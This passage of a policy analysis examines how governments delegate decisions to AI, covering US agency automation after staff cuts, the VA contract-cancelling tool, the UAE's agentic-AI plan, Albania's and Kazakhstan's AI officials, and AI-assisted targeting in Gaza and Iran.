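Mark and Morison studied policy documents from the United States, the EU and China from 2020 to early 2025. American documents described the problem as falling behind in innovation, European ones as a lack of public trust, and Chinese ones as threats to stability. But Mark and Morison found that since 2024 all three governments had softened their approach to regulation and put innovation ahead of precaution. Britain's plans are similar in tone. In its 2025 blueprint for AI, the government promised to "make Britain the world leader", and ministers expected the data Act as a whole to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

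In these statements, governments openly give competitiveness as a reason for lighter rules. The statements don't show that any government was worried about another country automating its benefit decisions. The governments mostly wanted to attract investment and help companies sell AI, which fits the economic competition that Simmons and colleagues describe. But a rule written to help banks automate lending can also let a ministry automate benefit decisions, so economic rivalry could indirectly spread delegation in welfare by removing legal obstacles.

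Lighter rules may not lead to rapid delegation, at least at first. Mark and Morison cite a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office in which 37% of 87 government bodies said they were using AI, while about 70% were testing or planning it. Concerns about regulation were slowing them, but so were money and practical difficulties.

The European laws also do not cover the decisions that military rivalry affects most directly. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR does not apply to national security. A benefits office may therefore have to let an official overrule its software, although neither law requires an army to do the same.

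## Automation in United States agencies after staff cuts

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he blamed cutbacks in staff and contract support. European law, by contrast, assumes that an agency has people to do the reviewing.

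Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. He would give them as few privileges as possible and let them run without a person only on a well-analysed network, with a buffer zone and continuous monitoring. He said the department already has the buffer zone. His plan would move the work beyond the second level of the ladder, where nothing happens until a person approves. It would reach the third or fourth level, depending on whether anyone watching could stop an agent in time.

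The precautions make sense for network security, where Rojas works, because they limit the damage a faulty agent can do. They would not help a farmer whose loan application an agent had wrongly refused, since that harm involves no network breach. Rojas was giving an opinion, not announcing department policy. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

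Still, Rojas described a different route to delegation from the Australian one, in which ministers approved a scheme. Suppose ten officials check 400 AI recommendations a day, which gives them 12 minutes for each. If four of them leave, the other six have about 7 minutes. If the agency then has the software produce twice as many recommendations to make up for the lost staff, they have less than 4 minutes. A person must still approve each recommendation, and no minister has approved a change, but the review is becoming a formality.

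### How much AI the agencies use

The Trump administration pushed out nearly 20,000 federal technology, data and telecommunications staff in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). Over the same period, civilian agencies reported many more uses of AI. The federal inventory published in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, meaning they can seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 215 of the high-impact uses.

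The growth in agencies' AI use is hard to measure. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%. Some of the increase came from fuller reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it started listing research projects. The inventory also includes retired systems, and nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not started.

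On the other hand, the total omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also let agencies leave out individual entries for ordinary commercial products, unless the use was high-impact. Above all, the total does not measure how much authority the systems have, since a chatbot that answers employees' benefits questions counts as much as a model that picks taxpayers to audit.

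The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, has lost nearly 40% of its workforce since October 2024, according to Federal News Network's *After DOGE-era cuts, GSA resumes hiring, scrutinizes in-office attendance for employees* (2026). It also aims to save a million hours of work through automation, roughly what 500 full-time employees do in a year. Its deputy head, Michael Lynch, said in Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) that the purpose was to free people for more valuable tasks and "not replace people".

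By June 2026 GSA was claiming to have saved about 900,000 hours. But FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours* attributes only about 400,000 of them to automation, and the rest to employees who reported processes that could be improved. In April Lynch had described a similar number of hours as savings the agency had "identified", so it is unclear how much work the software has taken over. GSA has since published its method for other agencies to copy, and has also started hiring again.

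### The tax agency's lost specialists

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would partly make up for staff losses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, FedScoop reported. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the cuts had also removed many of the people who build and supervise the IRS's AI. The research division lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and the team that oversees the agency's AI lost over three-quarters of its staff. The IRS had not worked out which skills it needed or how to replace the ones it had lost.

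Some of these losses slowed automation. A team under the chief technology officer stopped supporting 10 of its 11 AI projects. An official told GAO that the IRS might never use a model for choosing tax returns to audit, because there might be nobody to carry out the audits. Since a model like this needs staff to act on its choices, a shortage of staff can make software that acts alone more attractive.

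The losses also made it harder to keep track of the agency's uses of AI, because the team responsible for listing them had lost most of its people. The list had grown from 10 uses in 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but the auditors found that it left out several tools meant to help build criminal cases.

### An AI tool for cancelling contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Reading each one for half an hour would have taken more than 200 people the whole month.

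Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, thought the deadline was impossible without writing code. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then ran. ProPublica (2025), a news organisation that obtained the code and the list it produced, reported that he finished a first version on his second day. It worked as follows:

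1. The program gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of a contract, about 2,500 words.
2. The model extracted details such as the contract number and the total value.
3. The program showed the model the same opening pages again and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. The instructions told the model to spare "direct patient care" and to flag diversity programmes and work that VA staff could easily do themselves.
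4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees.

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts and made serious mistakes. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in a public database. It flagged internet connections for VA offices. It also recommended cancelling a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, even though it had recorded every detail of that contract as "not found".

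The model also flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could take over the work, although the department had a hiring freeze. ProPublica examined the model's instructions and found corrections only for past errors in which the model had flagged too few contracts.

Lavingia admitted the faults and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He added that VA staff had corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended without human review. The VA's press secretary called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed cancellations several times.

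Employees described a weaker check, and many could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their responses to 255 characters, or about 40 words. Democrats in Congress also argued that the process lacked individual human review, according to CDO Magazine's *Lawmakers Question VA’s Use of AI to Cancel Contracts* (2025).

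The tool's influence is hard to judge. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. It later reported that Senate Democrats had counted 655 cancellations in all. Even if the tool had flagged all 655, about two thirds of the flagged contracts would still have been in place by then, so the reviewers had not simply approved every recommendation to cancel.

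The list still determined which contracts staff had to defend. ProPublica reported that two senators complained that the VA's own list of cancelled contracts was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", which made it hard for Congress to check the department's account.

### What the budget office requires

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued new AI rules for federal agencies in April 2025, a few weeks after Lavingia wrote his tool. They cover the executive branch, except for AI in national security systems. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster and linked this to America's "global AI dominance". Rivalry therefore appears among the official reasons for faster adoption, although the staff cuts came from a domestic effort to shrink the government.

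The rules are stricter for high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. They presume that many uses in benefits, fraud detection, policing and immigration qualify. For these, an agency must:

- test the system before using it;
- assess its likely effects, get an independent review from within the agency, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
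- keep monitoring it;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight "suitable" for the use;
- give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

These rules do not require a person to approve each decision. An agency could adopt an arrangement like Rojas's, even for a high-impact use, if it showed that its monitoring was suitable. The rules also exclude software that only follows human-written instructions, so they probably would not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt. The EU's AI Act might not have covered those systems either. By its own terms, the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone wrongly accused by a system could not sue an agency merely for ignoring the memo.

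Small, temporary pilots are exempt from these requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive any requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. An agency that had lost most of its reviewers might argue that human review had become such an impediment, and so use the staff cuts to help justify dropping it.

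### Whether agencies comply

Agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact systems into compliance or stop using them. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information on risk management. Agencies may have had safeguards they did not report, and they had first published their inventories in January, before the deadline. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their entries around the deadline, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label.

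Agencies had also decided that 110 AI uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not high-impact. Many argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The Biden administration's rules had used a much broader test, covering systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Among the uses that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 32 lost the stricter label, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, and eight gained it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that the new wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

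The wording also makes nominal review useful to an agency. If an official signs every recommendation, the agency can claim that the official's judgment is the principal basis for the decisions, and so avoid having to test the system or train the official. The memo tries to prevent this by stating that a system can be high-impact even with human oversight. But the agency itself makes the initial judgment of whether a system is high-impact, whereas in the SCHUFA case an outside court examined how heavily the lender relied on the score.

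Auditors can still catch problems. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department had given hospital staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, creating "risks for patient safety", according to FedScoop.

### The gains, and the move to agents

The case for automation is strongest where people are waiting for something they need. The VA receives over 2 million disability claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one. In March 2025 a senior VA official told DOGE that a small pilot had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and proposed raising this to 30% and beyond. A veteran who cannot work would benefit greatly from getting an answer three months sooner. However, the 3% figure doesn't measure accuracy, and the pilot may have handled the easiest claims.

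The VA could keep much of this gain by letting software approve clear claims and sending the rest to a person. Mistakes would then mostly cost the government money instead of leaving a veteran without income, though the government may later ask for the money back, as Australia's did with welfare recipients.

Other reported gains come from tools with much less authority. GAO reported that IRS chatbots and voice bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 tax season, up from just over 5 million the year before. A State Department official told Will that its chatbot saves staff about two hours a week. Neither figure measures accuracy, but a diplomat can check a chatbot's summary before using it.

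AI agents are harder to check in this way. *Governing with agentic AI*, by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), explains that a person sets an agent's goal and limits but does not direct each step. The group's members come from several governments and wrote in their own names, not for the OECD. They expect agents to be valuable but warn that the technology is developing faster than the safeguards for it.

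In a survey of US federal technology executives, 15% said their agencies had deployed AI agents and 53% said theirs were exploring or testing them, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). A company that sells such software sponsored the survey, so the figures may be high. The Department of Veterans Affairs has awarded the software company Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion, and Salesforce says its agents there will help verify people's benefits. A Salesforce executive said its agents at the IRS will not pay out money or make final decisions.

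That limit may protect people less than it seems to. Suppose an AI agent checking a veteran's eligibility asks for a missing document, sets a two-week deadline and closes the file when no reply comes. The agent has made no final decision, but the veteran gets no money, and an official who sees only the list of open files will not know anything went wrong.

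## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of government on AI agents

On 23 April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven Gulf monarchies, announced that it would move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The cabinet set a single target for the whole government, whereas American agencies had been adopting agents one contract at a time. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He was acting on instructions from the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan.

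In November the cabinet approved a strategy for the project and a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries will build and run their agents. The systems officials have described so far have much less authority than the government promised in April.

### How the government judges its ministers

Sheikh Mohammed wrote on X that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. He added that he would measure performance across government by "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". Ministers and agency heads therefore have a personal reason to launch agents quickly.

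Suppose two ministers have the same AI agent for renewing permits, and each ministry handles 100,000 renewals a year. One minister launches the agent at once. The other spends six months comparing its decisions with those of experienced officials and finds that it wrongly refuses 2% of applicants. Meanwhile, the first minister's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 people, but the second minister looks slow. She will get the better assessment only if the assessors give enough weight to quality, which takes longer to measure than speed. Like the racing teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, ministers competing for a good assessment have a reason to cut their precautions.

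In May the cabinet put each minister in charge of the team converting their own ministry, as the state news agency WAM reported in *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, whose heads run the project, went further and promised to convert 75% of their own work, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

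### From "decision-making" to "human leads, AI enables"

The official wording became more cautious over the year. In May the government still wanted models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In June Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's executive committee, spoke of "AI assistant-supported models" and said agents would enhance people's abilities, not replace them (Gulf News' *Al Gergawi*). By August the project's guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). The November strategy aims for "models supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

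Translation may explain part of the change. The project's Arabic name uses a word that means "assistant", as in the headline of Al Bayan's *حكومة الإمارات تعقد ورشة عمل حول تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026). English versions usually translate this as "agentic", which suggests far more independence. Not all official language has become more modest. Two days after the cabinet approved the strategy, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) described FedAI as managing government processes "with little human intervention".

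"Human leads" can describe very different arrangements. A person leads if she approves every permit, and arguably also if she only sets the agent's goal and reads a monthly report. The workshop that announced the principle also presented a way of classifying tasks, which could matter more than the slogan because it could determine which decisions still need a person.

### What could count as half

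Officials have described the half as a share of sectors, services, operations, procedures and tasks, which are different things to count. Suppose a ministry has 100 procedures, of which 50 are internal, such as taking minutes or logging computer faults, and 50 serve the public. One public procedure, renewing permits, accounts for half of the ministry's cases.

| What the ministry counts | How it could reach 50% | What AI would decide |
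|---|---|---|
| Procedures in which AI gives some help | Give staff a drafting tool for the 50 internal procedures | Nothing |
| Cases that an agent handles | Automate permit renewals alone | Whether each applicant keeps a permit |
| Procedures that an agent completes alone | Automate any 50 procedures from start to finish | The result of all 50 |

If the government chooses the first measure, it can meet the target without handing any high-stakes decisions to AI. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted or AI-enabled services. He thought concerns about trust, governance and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

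The project's early work included many tasks that would fit a modest interpretation of the plan. In June, officials from 50 federal bodies began a 90-day exercise to list their services and operations. They chose ten priority areas for internal operations, including human resources, procurement, internal audit and building maintenance, according to Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities*. A separate part of the project covers public services, where one busy procedure could affect more people than dozens of internal ones.

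The November strategy also promises to cut the time needed for government operations by at least half and to improve the "quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%". The second promise is hard to interpret, because a ministry that gets 95% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate. It could cut its errors by 90%, from 5% of decisions to 0.5%, but to prove that, it would need to check samples of both old and new decisions.

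### What the first agents do

The government launched its first four agents in May at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials. The table places them on the ladder of delegation, which runs from giving advice at the first level to acting alone at the fourth. The placements are based on the descriptions in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*.

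| Agent | What it does | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Supports purchasing teams and speeds up their procedures | First or second |
| Tax audit | Helps verify data and review tax cases | First if auditors decide what a company owes, higher if the agent does |
| Customer service | Finds information for staff who deal with the public | First |
| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems | First for hard problems, perhaps third or fourth for routine ones |

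These descriptions don't clearly show that any agent has authority over a high-stakes decision. The tax agent comes closest, since a wrong tax demand could ruin a small business. The government expects it to speed up audits, which could leave auditors only nominally reviewing its work.

In September the cabinet introduced the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system that advises ministers. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes it as 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and laws, assess their likely effects and give a final recommendation on each subject. It also monitors how ministries carry out the cabinet's decisions. Formally it has no more authority than the customer service agent, but its advice concerns laws that apply to everyone in the country. Ministers who are assessed partly on their mastery of AI may hesitate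 to reject its recommendations. As with the eunuchs who carried the Tang emperors' messages, its influence will depend on how often ministers consult other sources.

From March 2027, people will be able to make requests in their own words through Mira, an AI assistant for government services. It will begin with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Mira will save people time without taking over any decision if it only fills in forms and passes them to officials, but if agents behind it also refuse work permits, the government will have delegated decisions over people's livelihoods.

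### Cost, speed and being first

In its April announcement, the UAE government said the plan would lower operating costs, raise productivity and speed up services. It also said it would be the first government in the world to use agents on this scale. Sheikh Mohammed told the May retreat that the project was "a model that will inspire the world".

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, told the retreat that early adopters would lead international rankings of governance and competitiveness, while governments that fell behind risked "a widening capability gap". He was describing competitive pressure over efficiency and standing, not security. In 2017 the UAE became the first country to appoint a minister for AI, which shows how much it values being first.

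### Who could force a correction

Robodebt lasted for years even though Australian newspapers reported its errors, recipients could sue and voters could remove the government. The UAE has weaker versions of these checks. The country has no political parties, its national assembly can only advise, and most residents are foreigners who can't vote. The law also punishes some criticism of the state. If an AI agent wrongly refused a foreign worker a permit, the worker might have to leave the country before anyone reviewed the case, and might never learn that an agent was involved.

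Manish Ranjan of IDC, a market research firm, told Computer Weekly that bias was a particular concern in a population with so many languages and cultures. He wants governments to establish which decisions software can make alone, which need human review and which people must make themselves, and to keep auditing the systems after launch. These precautions are sensible, but an audit helps only if somebody can make the government act on its findings.

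The UAE already resembles the rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues discussed, because it has large oil revenues. If agents also replace some of the officials who might question an order, its rulers will face even less resistance.

Officials reply that people will remain responsible. Abdullah Al Falasi, who heads the Dubai government's human resources department, said that AI "cannot replace human judgement or assume responsibility for decisions" (Gulf News' *Dubai leads debate on future of work* (2026)). The federal government says it will introduce agents in phases and assess their effects before extending them. It is also preparing a law on AI in health care (Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026)). The government reports 92% customer satisfaction with its priority services, which supporters can cite as evidence that it runs digital services competently.

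A monarchy could also correct a mistake faster than Australia did, because its rulers don't need to win a vote or protect a budget estimate they defended in parliament. But they would first have to hear about the mistake, and average satisfaction scores can stay high while an agent wrongly refuses a small group of people. Residents whose right to stay in the country depends on the government may also prefer not to complain.

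FedAI would make some corrections easier and others harder. It has a single gateway and lets ministries share agents, so engineers could probably stop a faulty agent everywhere at once, but the fault would also reach every ministry that had adopted the agent. The government also wants to redesign its procedures around AI instead of adding AI to the old ones. This may save more money, but a ministry that later wants to return decisions to officials will need new procedures as well as staff.

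### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, before the UAE announced its plan, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public tenders, but the government gave no details of how people would supervise it. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in public contracts is one of the obstacles. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable* therefore describes the appointment as a shortcut that avoids deeper reform.

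Diella had much less legal power than its title implied. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so authority stayed with a person. McGill International Review also notes that Albania did not plan to hand procurement to Diella alone.

More than a year later, even the limited role in procurement was still a plan. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj said that public procurement would start using AI in the autumn, according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (7 October 2026). An undated government notice, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, sets the target as autumn of the following year. In November, Diella presented a reform of government purchasing in a video message (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të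 Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Diella has acted as a spokesperson and a guide to public services, and there is no sign that it has awarded a contract.

Heads of the state agency that built Diella are under investigation over allegedly rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. No court has convicted them, and the tenders under investigation do not include Diella itself. Still, the case shows that an incorruptible machine is not enough to clean up procurement, because someone has to choose the criteria, enter the bids and control the software, and a dishonest official could do any of these jobs.

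### The board member in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in companies such as the national railway, went further on paper by giving an AI system a vote on its board of directors. It presented the system, SKAI, on 2 October 2025, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). SKAI draws on the board's decisions since 2008 and other internal documents. The fund hoped to make its management more transparent and reduce the influence of human factors. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chaired the first board meeting in which SKAI took part, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

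By January 2026 SKAI had attended six meetings with three to seven questions each, so it had voted on between 18 and 42 questions. In BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's head of digitalisation, said that SKAI and the other members had voted in favour of practically all of them. SKAI's vote made no difference to the result when everyone else voted the same way. It also writes an opinion on each question, which might have influenced the other members, but the votes alone don't show whether it did.

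The vote probably had no legal force either. An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment, and the regulator replied that, under Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can sit on a company's board. It added that the rule applies to all joint-stock companies, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director must bear personal responsibility. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported the reply on 15 January. When the board changed in March, Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* (2026) listed six people as its members and did not mention SKAI. In its annual report for 2025, Samruk-Kazyna now describes SKAI as a set of AI assistants for areas such as procurement and finance.

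In November 2026, anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive and others on suspicion of corruption, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). SKAI could judge only the questions and documents it received, so the arrests don't show that it failed. But a digital director offers little protection against misconduct that never reaches the board.

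### Has anyone copied the Emirates?

Neither Albania nor Kazakhstan could have copied the Emirati plan, because both acted about half a year before it. Kazakhstan also had a similar target before the Emirates did. In January 2026 Samruk-Kazyna's chief executive said that AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Премьер-министр төтенше жағдайларға қарсы күрес және алаяқтықтың заманауи түрлерін анықтау үшін цифрлық*. "Take part" is as vague as the Emirati 50%. Samruk-Kazyna might have taken the idea of giving AI a formal title from Albania, which had announced its minister three weeks earlier, but the software probably took longer than that to build, and the two governments gave different reasons for acting.

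By early December 2026, no other government had clearly named the Emirates as its model. But the UAE is looking for followers. It is working with the World Economic Forum to draft global principles for government strategy in the age of AI agents, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Shaping strategy in the Agentic AI era*. Ranjan expects other Gulf states to feel compelled to match the UAE, because he thinks it has raised the standard by which they compare their governments. This is plausible, but it is a forecast by an analyst whose firm serves the technology industry.

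Learning explains these cases worst of the four routes by which policies spread. Diella had awarded no contracts when Samruk-Kazyna gave SKAI a vote, and the UAE set its target before it had results from its own agents. The European Union pressed Albania to reduce corruption but did not ask for a virtual minister. Economic competition may have influenced the UAE, given Al Olama's remarks about rankings. The titles and publicity fit emulation best, since they make a government look modern whether or not the system decides anything. But there is little evidence that these governments influenced one another, and each could have acted independently as the technology improved.

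Governments' wish to be first may slow direct copying. Albania claimed the first AI minister, Kazakhstan the first digital director in its region, and the UAE the first government to use agents on a large scale. A fourth government would gain little prestige by repeating any of these, so it has a reason to claim a different first. That would produce more announcements without increasing the pressure on other governments to follow, as a cascade would.

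How the other Gulf states respond will be a fairly good indication of their motives. If they set their own percentage targets before Mira and the first agents have produced measurable results, they will be following the UAE for prestige or to compete for investment, whereas if they wait and adopt only the agents that worked, they will be learning from the UAE's experience.

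## Target selection in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli and US militaries say that software only helps them choose what to bomb and that a person makes the final decision, much like the Emirati slogan "human leads, AI enables." Reports from Gaza and Iran suggest that some of these people had too little time or information to notice a mistake. A wrong strike can't be undone the way a benefits office can refund a wrong debt, so reviewers have to catch mistakes beforehand.

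### From sensor data to a strike

The American military calls the sequence of steps that ends in an attack the *kill chain*. The table shows how it works with the Maven Smart System, which American commanders use to find targets and plan strikes. The details come mainly from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

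| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Combines more than 150 sources, such as drone video and radar, on one map | Decide what to watch |
| Detection | **Filters** images and draws a yellow box around possible targets | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Target list | **Recommends** which targets to strike first | Check what each site is and whether hitting it would serve the operation |
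| Choice of weapon | **Ranks** aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose one |
| Approval | Displays the assembled information | Lawyers review the target and a commander approves it |
| Strike | Shows live images of the result | Crews launch the weapon and analysts assess the damage |

Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Maven's developers had counted six points at which people took part. By 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions.

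However, a commander's approval depends on every earlier step. If the software labels a school bus a troop carrier and a tired analyst confirms the label, the commander will see the bus listed as a troop carrier.

### Lavender's list in Gaza

In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) described how the Israeli army found targets early in the Gaza war. Six intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system for identifying members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many features they shared with known militants, and people with high scores became potential targets. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their account.

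| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Unnamed officers |
| Review took about 20 seconds per target | One unnamed officer, describing his own practice |
| About 10% of identifications were wrong | Unnamed officers, who said the army knew this |
| A strike on a junior militant could kill 15 or 20 civilians | Two unnamed officers |
| Strikes on some senior commanders could kill more than 100 civilians | Unnamed officers |
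| The data were advisory and people made the key decisions | The Israeli military, officially |

According to the investigation, quoted in Longreads (2024), the 20 seconds went mostly on confirming that the target was male. The army assumed that all militants were men, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. If, for example, 10 of every 100 names were wrong and two of those 10 were women, the check would remove the two women and leave eight men who were not militants. It could not catch a male civil defence worker whose habits resembled a militant's, and Lavender's data reportedly included some civil defence workers.

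The short reviews look more like a choice about priorities than a necessity imposed by the number of names. This fits the officers' explanation that most people on the list were of low importance. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred officers working ten-hour days could have given every name half an hour in less than three weeks.

Goldfarb and Lindsay pointed out that one human judgment can cover many automated cases. In Gaza, commanders had to set the score that made someone a target and the number of bystanders a strike could kill. With these two rules, they settled most of what mattered about a strike before a reviewer saw the target's name. The rules also made each error worse. If the army allowed 15 civilian deaths and had the wrong man, a strike could kill 16 civilians and no militants.

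The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted the sharp contrast with the officers' description of human review as often "a rubber stamp". But according to Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI*, the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require an independent examination and an officer with a long list may still spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of how long reviews took and how many names officers rejected would help settle the matter, but the military holds them.

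The army's motive seems to have been speed. According to Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, wrote a 2021 book on combining human and artificial intelligence. The book argued that people were a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. Tech Brew reported that, according to a former chief of staff, another Israeli system could produce about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 per year previously. When a tool finds targets this quickly, the people who approve them become the bottleneck.

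### Where the figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military work. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir became the main contractor. The United States used the Maven Smart System in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* states that targeting output rose from fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven to more than 5,000 during the Iran war, and attributes this to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) official who spoke to Wired. The larger number seems to come from Manson's book, which quotes an unnamed NGA official. According to CSIS, that official said large language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together these gains would turn 100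 targets a day into 5,000.

*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports the official's claim that the system could "identify and hit" 5,000 targets a day. That figure describes the system's capacity, not what the military did in Iran. Manson wrote the book with a hypothetical future war in mind, probably one between the United States and China.

The actual number of strikes was much lower. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the military had used Maven for 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense reported. That averages 342 a day, about one-fifteenth of the claimed capacity. The busiest reported period was the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

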